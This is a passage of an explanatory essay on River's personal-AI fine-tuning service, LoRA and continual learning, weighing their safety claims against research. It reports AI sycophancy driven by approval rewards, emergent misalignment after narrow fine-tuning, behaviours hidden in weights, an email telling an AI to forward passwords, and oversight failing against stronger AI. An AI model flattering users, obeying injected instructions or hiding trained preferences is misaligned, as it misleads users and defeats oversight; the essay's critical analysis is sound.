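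Suppose an insurer wants a model that reads accident reports and picks out the amount claimed. Its programmers give the model one report and have it answer eight times. The insurer chooses what to reward, and in this case a short program gives each answer 1 if the amount is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two are right, the average score is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. In a common form of reinforcement learning, training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones a bit less likely, then moves on to the next report.

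Changing every weight in a large model is expensive. River therefore uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, known as an adapter. A language model consists mostly of large grids of numbers. If $W$ is one of these grids, LoRA replaces it with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, they hold 131,072 between them, less than 1% as many. After each round of training, River only has to send these few numbers to the machines that produce answers. Babuschkin told General Catalyst that LoRA makes it much cheaper to draw answers from a model while updating it.

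River says that a complex reinforcement learning run takes 15 to 20 minutes and that its service costs two to four times less than closed models. Stanciuc noted that nobody had independently tested either claim. In his interview, Babuschkin claimed only that someone with an AI coding agent could "implement" such a run in that time, which presumably means writing the code and starting it. A large run would usually take much longer to finish.

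Babuschkin has described the personal AI he wants to build as "yours, not rented". The current product is still partly rented, because customers pay River for each token (a word or part of a word) and a monthly fee to store their saved models. Customers control the training data and the reward, but to own the model fully they would also need to be able to run the trained adapter elsewhere, and River's AWS listing doesn't mention that option. River is also designing its own chip and plans hardware that would keep a personal AI physically close to its user. Later it wants to train models from scratch, give the weights away, and make money from tools for customising them.

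### Continual learning

Fine-tuning through the API takes a lot of data and some programming, so Babuschkin acknowledges that it isn't useful to everyone yet. He hopes to change this with continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new experience without losing what it already knows. A user might say "be more casual", and the model's weights would change to make it more casual.

He mentioned two ways to do this. One is online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps training on how its user responds to it. The other is on-policy self-distillation, which turns an instruction into a change in the weights. One copy of the model sees the instruction and another doesn't. The copy without it writes an answer $y$ to a message $x$, and the copy with the instruction $c$ works out how likely it would have been to write the same words. Training reduces the gap between them,

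$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x, c)\big)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the copy in training and KL measures how far its probabilities are from those of the other copy. Eventually it behaves as if it had the instruction in front of it.

Continual learning would make a model's behaviour harder to inspect. In February 2025, users found the instruction that shielded Musk from criticism because it was written in English and Grok could repeat it. If xAI had trained the same preference into Grok's weights, there would have been no written instruction for users to find.

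### The argument from trust

When he launched River, Babuschkin argued that safety is part of building a good personal AI. A good one would know its user and understand the user's goals, and the user could trust it to act for them. He called such an AI "by definition, highly aligned". By his reasoning, a company that builds one has also built a safe AI, at least for that user.

The definition takes for granted the trust that a developer has to earn. A bridge that people can trust to carry lorries is by definition strong, but that doesn't help an engineer decide how thick to make the steel. Much of alignment research is about how to build an AI that deserves trust, and how to tell whether it does. Knowing a user well doesn't make an AI trustworthy, since a con artist may understand a victim's goals perfectly.

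A more charitable reading is that Babuschkin was talking about incentives. A company that sells personal AI has to make it do what its users want, or they will leave. That is an advantage over a business that earns money from advertisers. But this incentive works much better for failures that users notice, such as a flight booked for the wrong day, than for failures that they can't see or that they even enjoy.

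Babuschkin told General Catalyst that someone might embed behaviours in the weights of an open model, and he gave this as a reason for America to build better open models than China's. Because LoRA leaves the original weights in place, a personal AI built on such a model could keep those behaviours without its user seeing them, even if it learned the user's habits well.

### Gwern's fuller version

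*Guardian Angels* (2026), by the writer known as Gwern, gives a more detailed account of where the trust might come from. It proposes an AI that tries to emulate one person's values and preferences, and Gwern has founded a one-person startup to build it. The AI would train on the person's emails, chats and past work. When unsure what they would want, it would ask, then train on the answer so it didn't have to ask again. The questions would be frequent at first and eventually fall to a few hard ones a day, but Gwern would distrust an AI that never asked.

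The idea draws on research into imitation learning. A system that only copies recorded behaviour can drift into situations the recordings never covered, where it makes more mistakes. If it errs on 1% of steps in a 100-step task, the worst-case total error grows with the square of the task's length, $0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$ units. If a teacher corrects it in the situations it gets into, the total error grows only in proportion to length, $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ unit, provided it can recover from its mistakes. That condition matters a lot for an AI with access to someone's bank account. The method also depends on the AI recognising when it is unsure.

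Gwern speculates that such an AI would be harder to hijack. A general chatbot that reads an email telling it to forward passwords may obey, because the request would be reasonable for some users. An AI that knew whose passwords they were would treat the email as suspicious. This is plausible for crude attacks, though people who know who they are still fall for phishing.

Gwern claims less than Babuschkin. *Guardian Angels* says these systems "cannot solve larger AI alignment problems" and presents them as one layer of defence among several. Gwern also thinks that a good system would cost more than $1,000 a month in mid-2026 and that most people don't want to run their own hardware. Babuschkin wants personal AI to be cheap enough for everyone.

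### Rewarding approval

Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, is a failure that users may enjoy. Suppose a woman shows her personal AI 100 business ideas, 30 good and 70 seriously flawed, and clicks "approve" whenever she likes the answer. An accurate AI gets 27 approvals for praising the good ideas and 28 for pointing out the flaws in the others, for a total of 55. A flattering AI praises everything and gets 27 approvals for the good ideas and 63 for the flawed ones, for a total of 90. Training on her clicks would push the AI towards flattery, even though the flattering AI was wrong about 70 of the 100 ideas.

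Something like this happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. In small trials before the release, users had seemed to like the new model.

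People also tend to trust flattering models more. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own, those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and trusted the model more, so a user's trust is poor evidence that an AI is aligned with that user.

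Knowing more about a user can make an AI more sycophantic. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park, Viana and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested models with and without that context. Giving the model a stored profile of the user increased excessive agreement the most, by 45% in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sample was small and results varied between models, but the finding counts against the assumption that an AI becomes better aligned with people as it learns more about them.

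Developers can reduce the problem by choosing a better reward. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) proposes recommendation systems that ask people a few days later whether something was worthwhile, instead of measuring what holds their attention. Suppose the woman rates the same answers again after three months, once she has seen how her ideas turned out. She might approve of 56 of the 70 criticisms but only 7 of the 70 pieces of false praise. If her view of the good ideas hasn't changed, the accurate AI gets 83 approvals and the other gets 34. Late ratings are harder to collect, though, and people don't always know what would have happened if they had taken different advice.

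Babuschkin compared online reinforcement learning to a recommendation system, the standard example of software that learns to hold people's attention in ways that harm them. Self-distillation looks safer in this respect because it follows an instruction instead of optimising for approval, although a user could still instruct an AI to stop criticising. Babuschkin says River is still exploring where each method fits best.

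### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning can also change much more than its user intended. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so it seems to depend on the apparent intent to deceive. *Nature* published a later version of the work in January 2026.

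A small LoRA adapter can be enough to cause this. Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned. In one test, they used a single adapter of the smallest possible size, with one column in $B$ and one row in $A$.

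Few of River's customers would deliberately train a model on bad advice, but a company's records may contain years of misleading sales emails, and a person's chats may contain many spiteful messages. It is uncertain whether such data would have the same effect, since it is much more mixed than the data in these experiments. Further training can also weaken a model's built-in safeguards, and a developer can't recall open weights once people have downloaded them.

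These findings also support one reply to the critics, that users can correct a model they own. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed the misalignment. An owner could do that without waiting for a big laboratory. But someone has to notice the problem first, and a person who enjoys an AI's flattery has little reason to retrain it.

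### Other people, and the case for many AIs

An AI can serve its user perfectly and still harm someone else. A landlord's AI might talk tenants into paying fees they don't owe, and it would do this better if it understood the landlord's goals better. An AI that emulates a dishonest person will probably be dishonest. Forethought acknowledges that people can make decisions they fully endorse but that are bad for the world, though it leans towards thinking that helping people decide better by their own standards does more good than harm.

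The user of River's current product is usually a company, which makes this problem more immediate. If the insurer rewards its model for low payouts, the model may be well aligned with the insurer but bad for the people making claims. Employees may not benefit either if the company uses the model to replace them.

The best argument for Babuschkin's approach is that centralized control of AI is dangerous too. He told General Catalyst that AI can't be "one large company that controls everything". Grok's history supports him, because a few lines in its prompt changed how it answered everyone. A person who controlled their own model would have escaped those changes. The owner of a much more capable AI would have far more power than that. Laws against fraud can restrain a dishonest landlord more easily than they can restrain a company or government that nobody can resist.

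Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, whose company Noeri also helps businesses build their own AI, make a related argument in *The plural of intelligence*. They warn of a single superintelligence "whose blind spots become the world's blind spots". If many AIs check each other's work, one may catch an error that another misses, but only if they are different enough to make different errors. A thousand personal AIs built with LoRA on the same open model would share nearly all their weights, and probably many of their blind spots.

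Variety also does little against deliberate misuse, where one bad actor may be enough. Gwern raises this problem with people who use AI to attack others, and answers that everyone will need a personal AI for protection. That could work against scams and propaganda, but it is less convincing for an attack on a power station, where having well-behaved AIs in most people's hands wouldn't help much.

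### Superintelligence

Babuschkin has said that the speed of AI progress surprised him and that he worries about what will be left for people to do. He seems to think the answer is for people to control the AI that does the work. Gwern argues more bluntly that companies will remove people from any process that people slow down. Owning an AI may not help a worker much if the employer owns one that does the same job. Babuschkin expects AI to take over the business of many existing companies, and he advises them to train their own models before the big laboratories learn from their data.

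He also told General Catalyst that he could imagine a future in which superintelligent systems are closed to everyone except large corporations and governments, and everyone else uses open models. He said in the same interview that open models might one day surpass closed ones.

If AI did split like that, it would weaken his argument about concentrated power. Most people would own an AI, but a few organisations would own much better ones. Personal AIs could still help people understand what those organisations were doing and resist some manipulation. Whether they could do more would depend on the gap in ability. Gwern estimates that open models have historically been 6 to 12 months behind closed ones. That gap may be small while progress is steady, but it could be decisive if AI began improving itself quickly.

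Tegmark, whose question about his children moved Babuschkin, worries more that nobody could control a superintelligence, not even its owner. He co-wrote *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which models oversight as a contest between a weaker supervisor and a stronger AI. Against an AI 400 Elo points stronger, the supervisor succeeded an estimated 52% of the time in a debate game and less than 14% in three other games. The games are simple, but the results cast doubt on the idea that people could always correct an AI much more capable than they are.

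In October 2025, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Tegmark isn't against useful AI that people can control, so he probably wouldn't object to the insurer's model for reading accident reports. Babuschkin seems to expect superintelligence to arrive, and is more concerned with who will have access to it.

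Babuschkin doesn't seem to have publicly signed the statement or *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. He may have disagreed with them or not been asked to sign. He also doesn't appear to have given a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, so it's hard to tell how large he thinks the danger is.
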